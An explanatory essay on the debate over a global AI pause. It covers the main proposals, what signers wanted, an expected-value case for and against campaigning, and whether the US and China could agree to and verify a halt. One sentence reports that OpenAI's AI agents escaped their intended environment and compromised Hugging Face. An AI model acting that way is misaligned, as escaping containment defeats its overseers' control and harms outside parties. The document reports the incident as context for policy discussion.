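# Supporting a global AI pause without supporting a campaign for one

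## What a global AI pause is and what it means to endorse or advocate one

A global AI pause is a proposed halt to frontier AI development, which means building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The halt would be set by an agreement that binds all the leading countries and developers and lets each check on the others. No such pause has happened yet. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. PauseAI, an international volunteer movement, has since asked for a longer halt under a treaty. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit AI that would far outperform people at essentially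 every mental task.

Someone who "supports a pause" may have any of these demands in mind. The word "support" is just as loose, since it can mean saying one would back a pause under certain conditions or campaigning for one as a job. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Holly Elmore organises protests for a pause as her job, as she explained in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

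### Why some people want a pause

The main reason for a pause is fear of losing control of AI. Developers train a frontier model on vast amounts of data and then test what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Researchers call the problem of getting such a system to reliably do what its makers intend *alignment*. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

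In PauseAI's *FAQ*, AI safety specialists' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome, such as human extinction, range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%, so a very worried minority pulls the mean up. PauseAI warns that both samples may be biased, since people worried about AI tend to choose safety work, while AI research attracts the more hopeful.

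A pause would give researchers time to learn more about controlling AI and give society time to prepare. The blogger Scott Alexander describes both uses in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his account of a debate on pausing among people who already thought AI dangerous. He adds that alignment research goes better with advanced models to experiment on, so a six-month pause may be more useful later than now. Elmore puts more hope in research that doesn't need stronger models. She told The Inside View that such work has never had funding and attention on the scale of the Manhattan Project and might go very differently if it did. She did not promise results, but said that if fifty years of pause brought no progress, the case for stopping altogether would be clearer.

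People who fear AI can still want a pause to be short. Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thinks that without AI the chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century is above 50%, with synthetic biology the most likely cause. These numbers are guesses, but they make a brief, well-designed pause look attractive and a permanent ban look worse than the risk it would remove.

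### What would stop, for whom and until when

Many proposals set the limit by computing power. Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling for a training run. They also cite a figure of 10²⁰ operations per second for the capacity of a cluster of chips. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours.

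Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer this measure to tests for dangerous abilities because a regulator can apply it before the model exists, and because tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. Its weakness is that training methods improve, so a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take fewer in a few years. They therefore want an expert panel to keep revising the ceiling.

The alternative is to define the ban by the goal of the research, prohibiting only work towards superintelligence. That allows more research, but someone has to judge which projects might lead to superintelligence.

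In a unilateral pause, unlike a global one, one country or company stops while others continue. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported. People who want a global pause disagree about whether a national one would be worth having without it. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a US moratorium on training runs beyond the state of the art was "probably a good thing", even with no sign yet of international enforcement. The moratorium would last until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks. PauseAI also wants individual countries to act immediately, but does not expect any of them to hold back for long while rivals continue.

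Pauses also differ in when they start and end. Alexander describes a simple pause for a fixed term and a total stop, which he thinks could delay dangerous models for a few decades, until ordinary computers become powerful enough to train them. An intermediate option is a pause that lasts until governments have set up a regulator. David Manheim, a participant in the debate, suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small models quickly and be strict with frontier ones.

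A conditional pause starts only when the parties see a danger sign they agreed on beforehand. Alexander describes a similar idea, a "surgical" pause, in which developers continue until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. A two-year lead would allow a pause of almost two years. Elmore rejects the idea outright. She told The Inside View that nobody knows where the danger begins, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem.

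Finally, pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Hassabis was talking about pacing when he said at the same Davos meeting that "a slightly slower pace" might be good. More than 1,200 AI company employees were also talking about pacing when they asked Washington in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

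The terms have so many meanings that people can easily end up arguing about different things. After the debate, Manheim said his biggest surprise was how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters had not proposed.

### Three calls and their exact demands

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and said outright that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute said that training computation could serve as the measure of "more powerful" and conceded that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer than six months.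 The labs did not stop, and six months later Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to.

PauseAI's demand has no end date. PauseAI (2024) wanted nobody to train a model stronger than GPT-4 until developers had learned to make such models safe and society could control them democratically. A treaty would create an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to approve or refuse large training runs. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) called the pause "temporary" and had replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 itself scored roughly that, so the threshold hardly changed. The pause could still be permanent, because under both versions PauseAI would never permit the training if alignment proved unsolvable.

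PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, call a pause "an instrument, not our end goal" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. They keep to one demand because they think a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. Elmore, who runs the separate PauseAI US, writes in *Pause World* that both a treaty and a pause "could be implemented in numerous ways", and that even a deal between the United States and China alone would be an improvement.

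The Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its single sentence contains a prohibition and two conditions for lifting it, but no threshold, treaty or agency.

| | Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | PauseAI proposal, February 2025 | Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 |
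|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of general AI above 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP or an expected 86% on MMLU, unless its safety is guaranteed | Development of superintelligence |
| Who stops | All AI labs | All countries, by treaty, with the US and China crucial | No party named |
| Until when | At least six months | Until developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
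| Means | A public, verifiable halt by the labs, with a government moratorium as fallback | An international agency, chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | None named |

### What the signers wanted

A signature on any of these texts is weak evidence of what the signer wants. In spring 2023 two MIT students wrote to 143 people, most of them among the earliest signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause. They heard back from 37 and spoke with 21 of them. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates signed although he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

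They signed for other purposes. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, hoped to give companies cover for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted regulators to take notice. Stuart Russell, who advised on the letter's drafting, wanted a pause so that "regulation can catch up" (quoted in Sharma, 2025). The signatories disagreed even more about what should happen next. James Koppel thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and would give up powerful AI over even a 1% risk of extinction. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who also signed, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

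The sample is small and includes only people willing to talk, so it cannot show how common each view was among the roughly thirty thousand signers. But Alexander's experience suggests the same thing. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, though many of the participants had signed the letter. He concluded that the six-month pause was a compromise between several positions, and that people had signed to show support for one of those positions.

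The 2025 statement is much shorter, but its signers still read it differently. Hardin (2026) collected their comments for the Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Tegmark said that "experts want to ban" the race to superintelligence. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke of what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests a delay. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary, which sounds more like a refusal to build it at all.

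Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had declined to sign the 2023 letter, defended the 2025 statement in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025). He took it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions, and did not regard it as a call to pause now. On that reading, the prohibition stops the leading labs if superintelligence is close, but stops almost nothing today if it is many years off.

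The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed the statement, objected to a clause that some supporters thought conciliatory. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain "never", but he could not see how existing research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone has shown superintelligence to be safe.

### From holding the view to campaigning

There are several steps between believing a pause would be good and working for one, and people stop at each of them. A person can keep the view private or state it when asked, as Hassabis did at Davos. Stating it may require little sacrifice, and Hassabis attached a condition that nobody was close to meeting: he and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said they could not slow down alone.

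Signing is more public, because the signer's name stays on a list that journalists and opponents can quote. It also does not always fit the order of the steps, since Vardi and Perilli signed a call for a pause they did not want.

Giving money, lobbying and protesting are pause advocacy in the full sense of public or political work meant to bring about a pause. This work has been small in scale. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total resources since 2023 at about $600,000, spread over more than 15 countries. Elmore's first protest, outside a Meta office in San Francisco, drew 25 people. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300. Its supporters also write to politicians, hand out flyers and volunteer, and the group held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026.

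A few people go further and make it their job. Elmore did so after the 2023 letter, when polls showed strong public support for regulating AI and she found fewer colleagues willing to act on it than she had expected. She told The Inside View that many organisations that outsiders take for opponents of PauseAI do not in fact oppose it. She said their staff often agree with her in private, but worry that confronting the labs will damage other groups' relations with them, or ask her to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident alarming enough to rouse the public. She did not name the organisations, so it is hard to judge how many there are. Some of the people she describes are in-principle supporters, who think a global pause would be good but do not favour campaigning for one now.

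## Why thinking a pause would be good does not settle whether to campaign for it

Someone can want a global AI pause and still think it would be a mistake to campaign for one. Deciding whether to campaign requires more than imagining a world with a pause and judging whether it would be good. It also requires guessing what a campaign would achieve, which might be the pause, a poor version of it, or nothing.

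### The calculation

The reasoning fits into one formula:

> Value of campaigning = Δp(good pause) × gain from a good pause + Δp(second-best pause) × its gain or loss + side effects on other policies − what the same effort would achieve elsewhere

Δp is the change in probability that the campaign causes. If a good pause has a 2% chance without the campaign and a 3% chance with it, Δp is one percentage point, the same as for a rise from 50% to 51%. A second-best pause is a weaker or distorted version that politics might produce instead of the one campaigners want, such as a halt in one country while its rivals keep building. Gains and losses are relative to having no pause.

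A person's opinion of a global pause affects only one term in the formula, the gain from a good pause. Most of the usual objections to campaigning are about the other terms. People who think a global pause is out of reach put Δp(good pause) close to zero. Those who fear the wrong kind of pause expect a campaign to raise the chance of a harmful second-best version more than the chance of a good one. The objection that the effort would do more good elsewhere is about the amount subtracted at the end. Timing affects several terms, since a campaign might move politicians more after a serious accident, and a pause might be worth more once researchers have stronger models to study.

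Fears of a backlash are mostly about a campaign's side effects. A politician who comes to link all AI safety work with a demand for a halt may reject milder rules too. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo thought public advocacy for strong governance measures could be valuable but saw a downside to "pause AI" campaigning specifically. He urged campaigners who thought the downside worth accepting to look for ways to get the same benefits with less of it. Ngo worked on AI governance at OpenAI, and agreed to add a note on his conflict of interest after a reader suggested it.

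An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose a good pause would raise humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI by 20 percentage points, and a second-best pause would lower it by 5. A campaign would raise the chance of a good pause by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of a second-best one by 1, with no side effects. The campaigners' other work would have raised the chance of survival by 0.08 points. The higher chance of a good pause then adds 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 points, and the higher chance of a second-best pause subtracts 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Subtracting the forgone work leaves 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. The campaigners would do better to stick to their other work, although they think a good pause would be enormously valuable.

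If the campaign instead raises the chance of a good pause by 1%, the total is +0.07. Nobody's view of the pause itself has changed. The break-even point is a rise of 0.65%. Other changes can have the same effect:

| Change from the first case | Good pause | Second-best pause | Forgone work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Campaign adds 1% to the chance of a good pause | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
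| Second-best pause does neither good nor harm | +0.10 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Second-best pause adds 5 points of survival | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| Campaign adds 1%, but a good pause is worth only 10 points | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Someone who thinks a second-best pause would be mildly good gets the same answer as someone who is twice as hopeful about the campaign. The answers also depend on differences of half a percentage point in the chance of a treaty, which are far smaller than anyone can forecast. Anyone who gets −0.03 or +0.07 by this method should therefore treat the conclusion as tentative.

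The value of the work people would give up to campaign also varies. A researcher with a promising idea for controlling AI would give up more than a student with free evenings, so the two could agree on every probability and still be right to choose differently. The example also includes only survival, leaving out the medicines and other benefits that a pause would delay. People who give weight to those delays will estimate a smaller gain from a good pause.

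### Two statements from October 2023

Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, writing in the same month, each carefully set out a position that supports a global AI pause but not a campaign for one. Both were promoting responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the protections it must have in place before going further. A good RSP also says when the company would have to stop, which makes it a kind of conditional pause.

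Christiano is an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team helped to develop the idea of RSPs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that "if the world were unified around the priority of minimizing global catastrophic risk", a pause could cut risk significantly further than RSPs would, provided it was global, long-lasting and effectively enforced, and extended to the production of some computing hardware. He did not think the world was unified in this way. He also expected the pause to have other significant costs and thought it unlikely to happen "without much clearer evidence of serious risk". For these reasons, he did not want it to be "the only option on the table".

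He was much less sure about a pause in the West alone. Some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules during the pause, and if chip factories kept running, developers could catch up quickly afterwards. He thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, but he considered the current risk low enough for a company or country to defend carrying on if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to growing danger.

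Christiano's preference for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) depends heavily on how much he expected them to reduce risk. He thought very good ones could reduce it perhaps tenfold. If he is right, even a perfect pause would add little. For example, if the risk of catastrophe were 60%, very good RSPs would lower it to 6%, so a pause could remove at most six more percentage points.

The 60% comes from a commenter under Christiano's post, who called the tenfold claim "wild" and eventually settled on a reduction by a factor of about 1.25, which would lower 60% only to 48%. The commenter also thought that even if a strong international treaty came into force, it would lower the risk only from about 60% to about 50%, because alignment might be very hard and treaties are difficult to enforce. That is half the gain assumed in the worked example, and it is enough to make the more hopeful campaign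 a losing one again, as the last row of the table shows. In March 2026 the commenter noted that they no longer held the treaty estimate.

Christiano replied that his tenfold figure already assumed international coordination to regulate AI. He said very good RSPs would "effectively require a much longer pause" if alignment proved extremely difficult. He did not know whether such a pause would be feasible even then, but he thought it would be easier to get once good safety standards existed and developers had found dangerous abilities in their systems. He also thought it would need less political will than a global moratorium now. His alternative to campaigning for a pause could therefore also lead to one, though later and only if the evidence called for it. Much of his disagreement with campaigners was about how best to bring a pause about.

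Karnofsky wanted more than many campaigners had asked for. In *We're not ready* he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built such AI soon and in roughly the current way. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI beyond the state of the art, which would also cover the chips most useful for large training runs and research that makes training more efficient. The world would lift the pause when it could go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then reimpose it. Karnofsky thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades, whereas the open letter of that March had asked for a six-month pause.

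Yet he had no settled view on whether to prioritise advocacy for any particular policy. His main worry was that campaigning now might produce a "partial pause", and he was unsure whether that would be good or bad. He thought the US moratorium would probably be good, but he also imagined a bad version, a pause by executive order with patchy enforcement and no limits on hardware or algorithms, which the other party would probably overturn on taking power. He stressed that he had little confidence in either judgement. In the formula, this is doubt about whether the second-best pause counts as a gain or a loss. In the table, changing the value of that pause from −5 to +5 is enough to reverse the answer.

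He also thought people with very different views could support RSPs, including those who considered the dangers remote and those who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead. He doubted that anyone could build such a broad coalition around the pause he preferred.

Karnofsky still wanted some people to campaign. He wrote in a footnote that "at least someone should be trying it", because an attempt would show how feasible it was to mobilise the public and what partial victories were likely. The formula has no term for the value of this information. Others can learn about Δp even from a campaign that fails, and they learn more from the first few campaigners than from the thousandth. Karnofsky also worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported, and said he would not want to be "even a small obstacle to big things happening".

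Karnofsky disclosed at the top of the post that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader, who agreed with the first half of the post, asked how far those interests explained his support for RSPs. Outsiders can't answer that question. Readers can check his argument about partial pauses without knowing his motives, but his guesses about which partial pauses would be good rest on little besides his own judgement, so his conflict of interest matters more there.

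### Karnofsky's later position

Karnofsky has since moved further from fixed promises to stop. He joined Anthropic and led the development of the third version of its RSP, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2026) published the new version on 24 February 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky now considers the old strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals.

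GovAI gives two of the reasons for the change. If Anthropic slowed down to put protections in place and its rivals did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

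In 2023, people who supported a pause in principle could work on RSPs instead of campaigning for one. RSPs appealed to Karnofsky partly because they could help establish wide agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be right, which he called "extremely valuable." Anyone who worked on RSPs for that reason got a weaker commitment to stop than they had hoped for, at least from Anthropic, so their work was worth less than it had seemed. But campaigning would not necessarily have achieved more, because the competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise is also one of the main obstacles to a global pause.

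### "Unlikely" and "badly executed"

In the comments on Christiano's post, readers argued about whether people who think a global pause would be good should say so loudly. One commenter quoted his sentence about a unified world and wrote that it "really needs to be shouted from the rooftops". The commenter feared that the public would otherwise hear "responsible scaling policy" and conclude that pushing ahead was as safe as could be, when companies were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate.

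A second commenter agreed that a sufficiently good pause would solve the problem but did not want people shouting about it. The commenter thought many causes had suffered from a kind of purity test, in which scientists had to endorse the most extreme policy because it would work if they had a magic button. The commenter gave the example of climate change, saying that ending capitalism might solve it but that making every climate scientist say so would not help.

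People who replied raised two objections to this. The first was that the comparison is flawed, because a revolution would not be the most effective climate policy even if it succeeded, whereas a good pause, if it succeeded, would be the most effective AI policy. A pause also means holding off from a radical change to society, which a revolution would be. The second objection was that saying "if this happened, it would solve the problem" is not the same as endorsing a policy. A person can say that and also name the policy they think most likely to work in practice.

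The second commenter doubted that the general public would take in so much nuance. The critic then asked only that the point appear in every detailed policy document, not on bumper stickers. The critic thought it important that everyone with significant influence on policy know that many experts considered a pause ideal and doubted only whether it was achievable in the right form. If most of these people never learned this, a stop would be much less likely.

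Another participant then distinguished two reasons for not supporting a pause. Some people think a pause would be better than the policy they are pushing but is unlikely to happen. Others think it would be badly executed and do harm. The participant said that campaigners such as PauseAI object only to the first group.

They have a point, because the formula includes the change a campaign would make to the chance of a pause, not the chance itself. A pause that is very unlikely is usually also hard to make more likely, but a 2% chance that a campaign can raise to 3% is worth more effort than a 60% chance that it cannot alter. Someone who argues that a pause is too unlikely to be worth campaigning for also needs to claim that campaigning would barely help.

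Even where that claim is true, it is a poor reason for keeping quiet, because speaking takes so little effort. Suppose, in the first worked example, that a public statement moves both probabilities by a thousandth as much as the whole campaign does. The good pause contributes 0.00010 points and the second-best pause takes away 0.00005. The statement takes an hour to write, so the forgone work subtracts almost nothing and the total is positive. On the same numbers that made the campaign a mistake, someone who supports a global pause in principle should still say publicly that it would be good, then return to their other work.

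Damage to the speaker's reputation could undo that result. A commenter on another post from the same month, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, described "poisoning the well". Newcomers bring a proposal to Washington without knowing how Congress works, and staffers are polite to them but dismiss them afterwards. When an established group brings a similar proposal six months later, it has to overcome that first impression. The commenter thought the effect was real and had heard at least one second-hand story of someone losing standing by speaking openly about superintelligence, but had much less experience of government than the people interviewed. Some AI company employees may see similar risks in their own workplaces. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement asking for help in building the tools for a slowdown, had 1,134 signatures in a copy that the GitHub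 user akrolsmir (2026) saved, and 267 of them were anonymous. The copy doesn't explain why, but nearly a quarter is a large share for a request that stops well short of a pause.

A person who expects a pause to be badly executed has a much stronger reason not to campaign, and that reason grows as a pause becomes more likely. They can still discuss pauses publicly, as Karnofsky did when he said which pause he wanted, which he would accept and which he thought would do harm. A vague call for "a pause" might help bring about any of these.

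The two reasons are easy to mix up, because the political obstacles that make a good pause unlikely can also turn an attempt at one into something worse. People who support a pause in principle can tell which reason moves them by imagining that someone else's campaign has succeeded and governments are about to negotiate a halt. They should be delighted if they held back only because a pause was unlikely, but worried if they expected it to be carried out badly.

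Some campaigners think silence is wrong whatever its expected effects. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argue this in *Lying is cowardice not strategy* (2023), the post where the story about Washington appeared. They wrote that "in a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks). They said that many people in AI safety believed this but had misled everyone else by not stating it publicly and by giving more prominence to other beliefs.

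Christiano replied in the comments that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this seemed costly and politically challenging. Another commenter would "absolutely press" a button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but saw no great need to get everyone else to say the same. The commenter who had talked to policy staff thought it normal in politics to leave many beliefs unsaid, and reserved the word "lie" for a misleading answer to a direct question. This dispute is about how much candour people owe the public, so better estimates of Δp would not settle it.

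### Doing one's part when others will not do theirs

Philosophers debate a similar problem about individual choices. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) describes Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and no review will be written, whereas if he declines, a less expert colleague will write one. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he could do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he should decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Someone who campaigns for a global pause because it is the best plan for humanity, whatever others are likely to do, reasons rather like a possibilist. But Procrastinate could write the review if he chose to, while no campaigner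 can choose for Beijing or OpenAI, so even a possibilist may treat other people's refusal as a fact to work around. The formula is actualist, because it counts only what would happen if the campaign went ahead. That does not by itself count against campaigning, since what others do may depend partly on who campaigns.

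## The objection that a global pause is not achievable

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei explained what stood in the way of slowing AI development. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) records that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within one or two years. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said the slower pace he favoured would help society get things right but would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told Amodei he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them.

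Later that month, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The method for building powerful AI is simple, he argued, so if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would convince them to stop, because AI is worth so much to them and the means of enforcement are so weak. He thought democracies could gain a few years by denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, and could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He also saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be right, if clearer evidence of imminent danger appeared.

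People who call a global pause infeasible may doubt that the US and Chinese governments will want one, that each can check on the other, that the agreement can restrain countries that refuse to join, or that it will last. A pause fails if any of these conditions is missing, but a campaign can do much more about some of them than about others.

### What governments would have to agree to

One of the most detailed designs for a pause is a draft treaty from November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite.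 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much compute, though people could keep using existing ones.

The coalition would enforce these limits by controlling the chips. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could do part of the inspectors' work.

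Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after four years of unrestricted research, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The coalition would therefore prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

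They acknowledge that the plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also don't expect governments to accept it all at once. Their six-stage path begins with a joint declaration by the two governments that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The governments then open secure channels and notify each other before large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. In the fifth, the world would solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth it would put the solutions into practice.

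### Whether Washington and Beijing could want a pause

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 the United States and China were "not sufficiently concerned" about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, because governments already impose strict rules on much smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. But this forecast depends on leaders being persuaded, and the size of a risk doesn't guarantee that they will be.

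Many sceptics think that even well-informed governments would race. A country that stops while its rival continues falls behind, so each does better to continue whatever the other does. Both might still prefer a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test when this reasoning holds. Two of the paper's seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which issued the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

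In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control, a figure the researchers base on surveys of experts. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. Each state's expected payoff is:

> P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the state's level of safety, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and r is its rival's level of safety. W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth nothing when W is 1. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state. It can exceed 1, because extinction may be far worse than coming second.

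Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and uncertainty about how to build superintelligence is low (0.1 on the researchers' scale). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. When C is 5, a state that races against a pausing rival can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5) = 0.08. If it pauses too, it can expect 0.50. The same formula gives the other payoffs:

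| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is below 1.6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as the sceptics say. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other. A joint pause is then stable, but so is a race, because a state that expects its rival to race will race as well. When C is above 8.9, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

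A gap between the states makes agreement harder. If one leads by 0.2 on the researchers' scale, the follower will not join a pause unless C is above about 3.6. The leader, which will probably win anyway, would pause if C is above about 1.4, even if the follower kept racing. Between those values, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, which is roughly what American opponents of a pause fear from China.

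The model makes a pause look easier to achieve than it would be. In the model, states that pause together still have an even chance of a safe win later, so a pause is worth 0.50 to each of them. A government that hoped to lead the world might value a halt of several decades at less than that. The model also leaves out the possibility that states would cheat in secret.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and we can learn little from it about the Chinese government. Amodei thinks politics has since moved the other way, and that the opportunities of AI now drive many decisions that fear of it might have driven before.

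### Checking that the other side has stopped

Even if both governments wanted a pause, each would worry that the other was still training models in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could reliably control the chips they know about, because they could cut the power to a whole facility if necessary. They also think governments could track new chips, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one type of machine needed to print them. The export controls Amodei supports depend on the same bottleneck, and he writes that they seem to "mostly just work". This is in tension with his claim that there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt.

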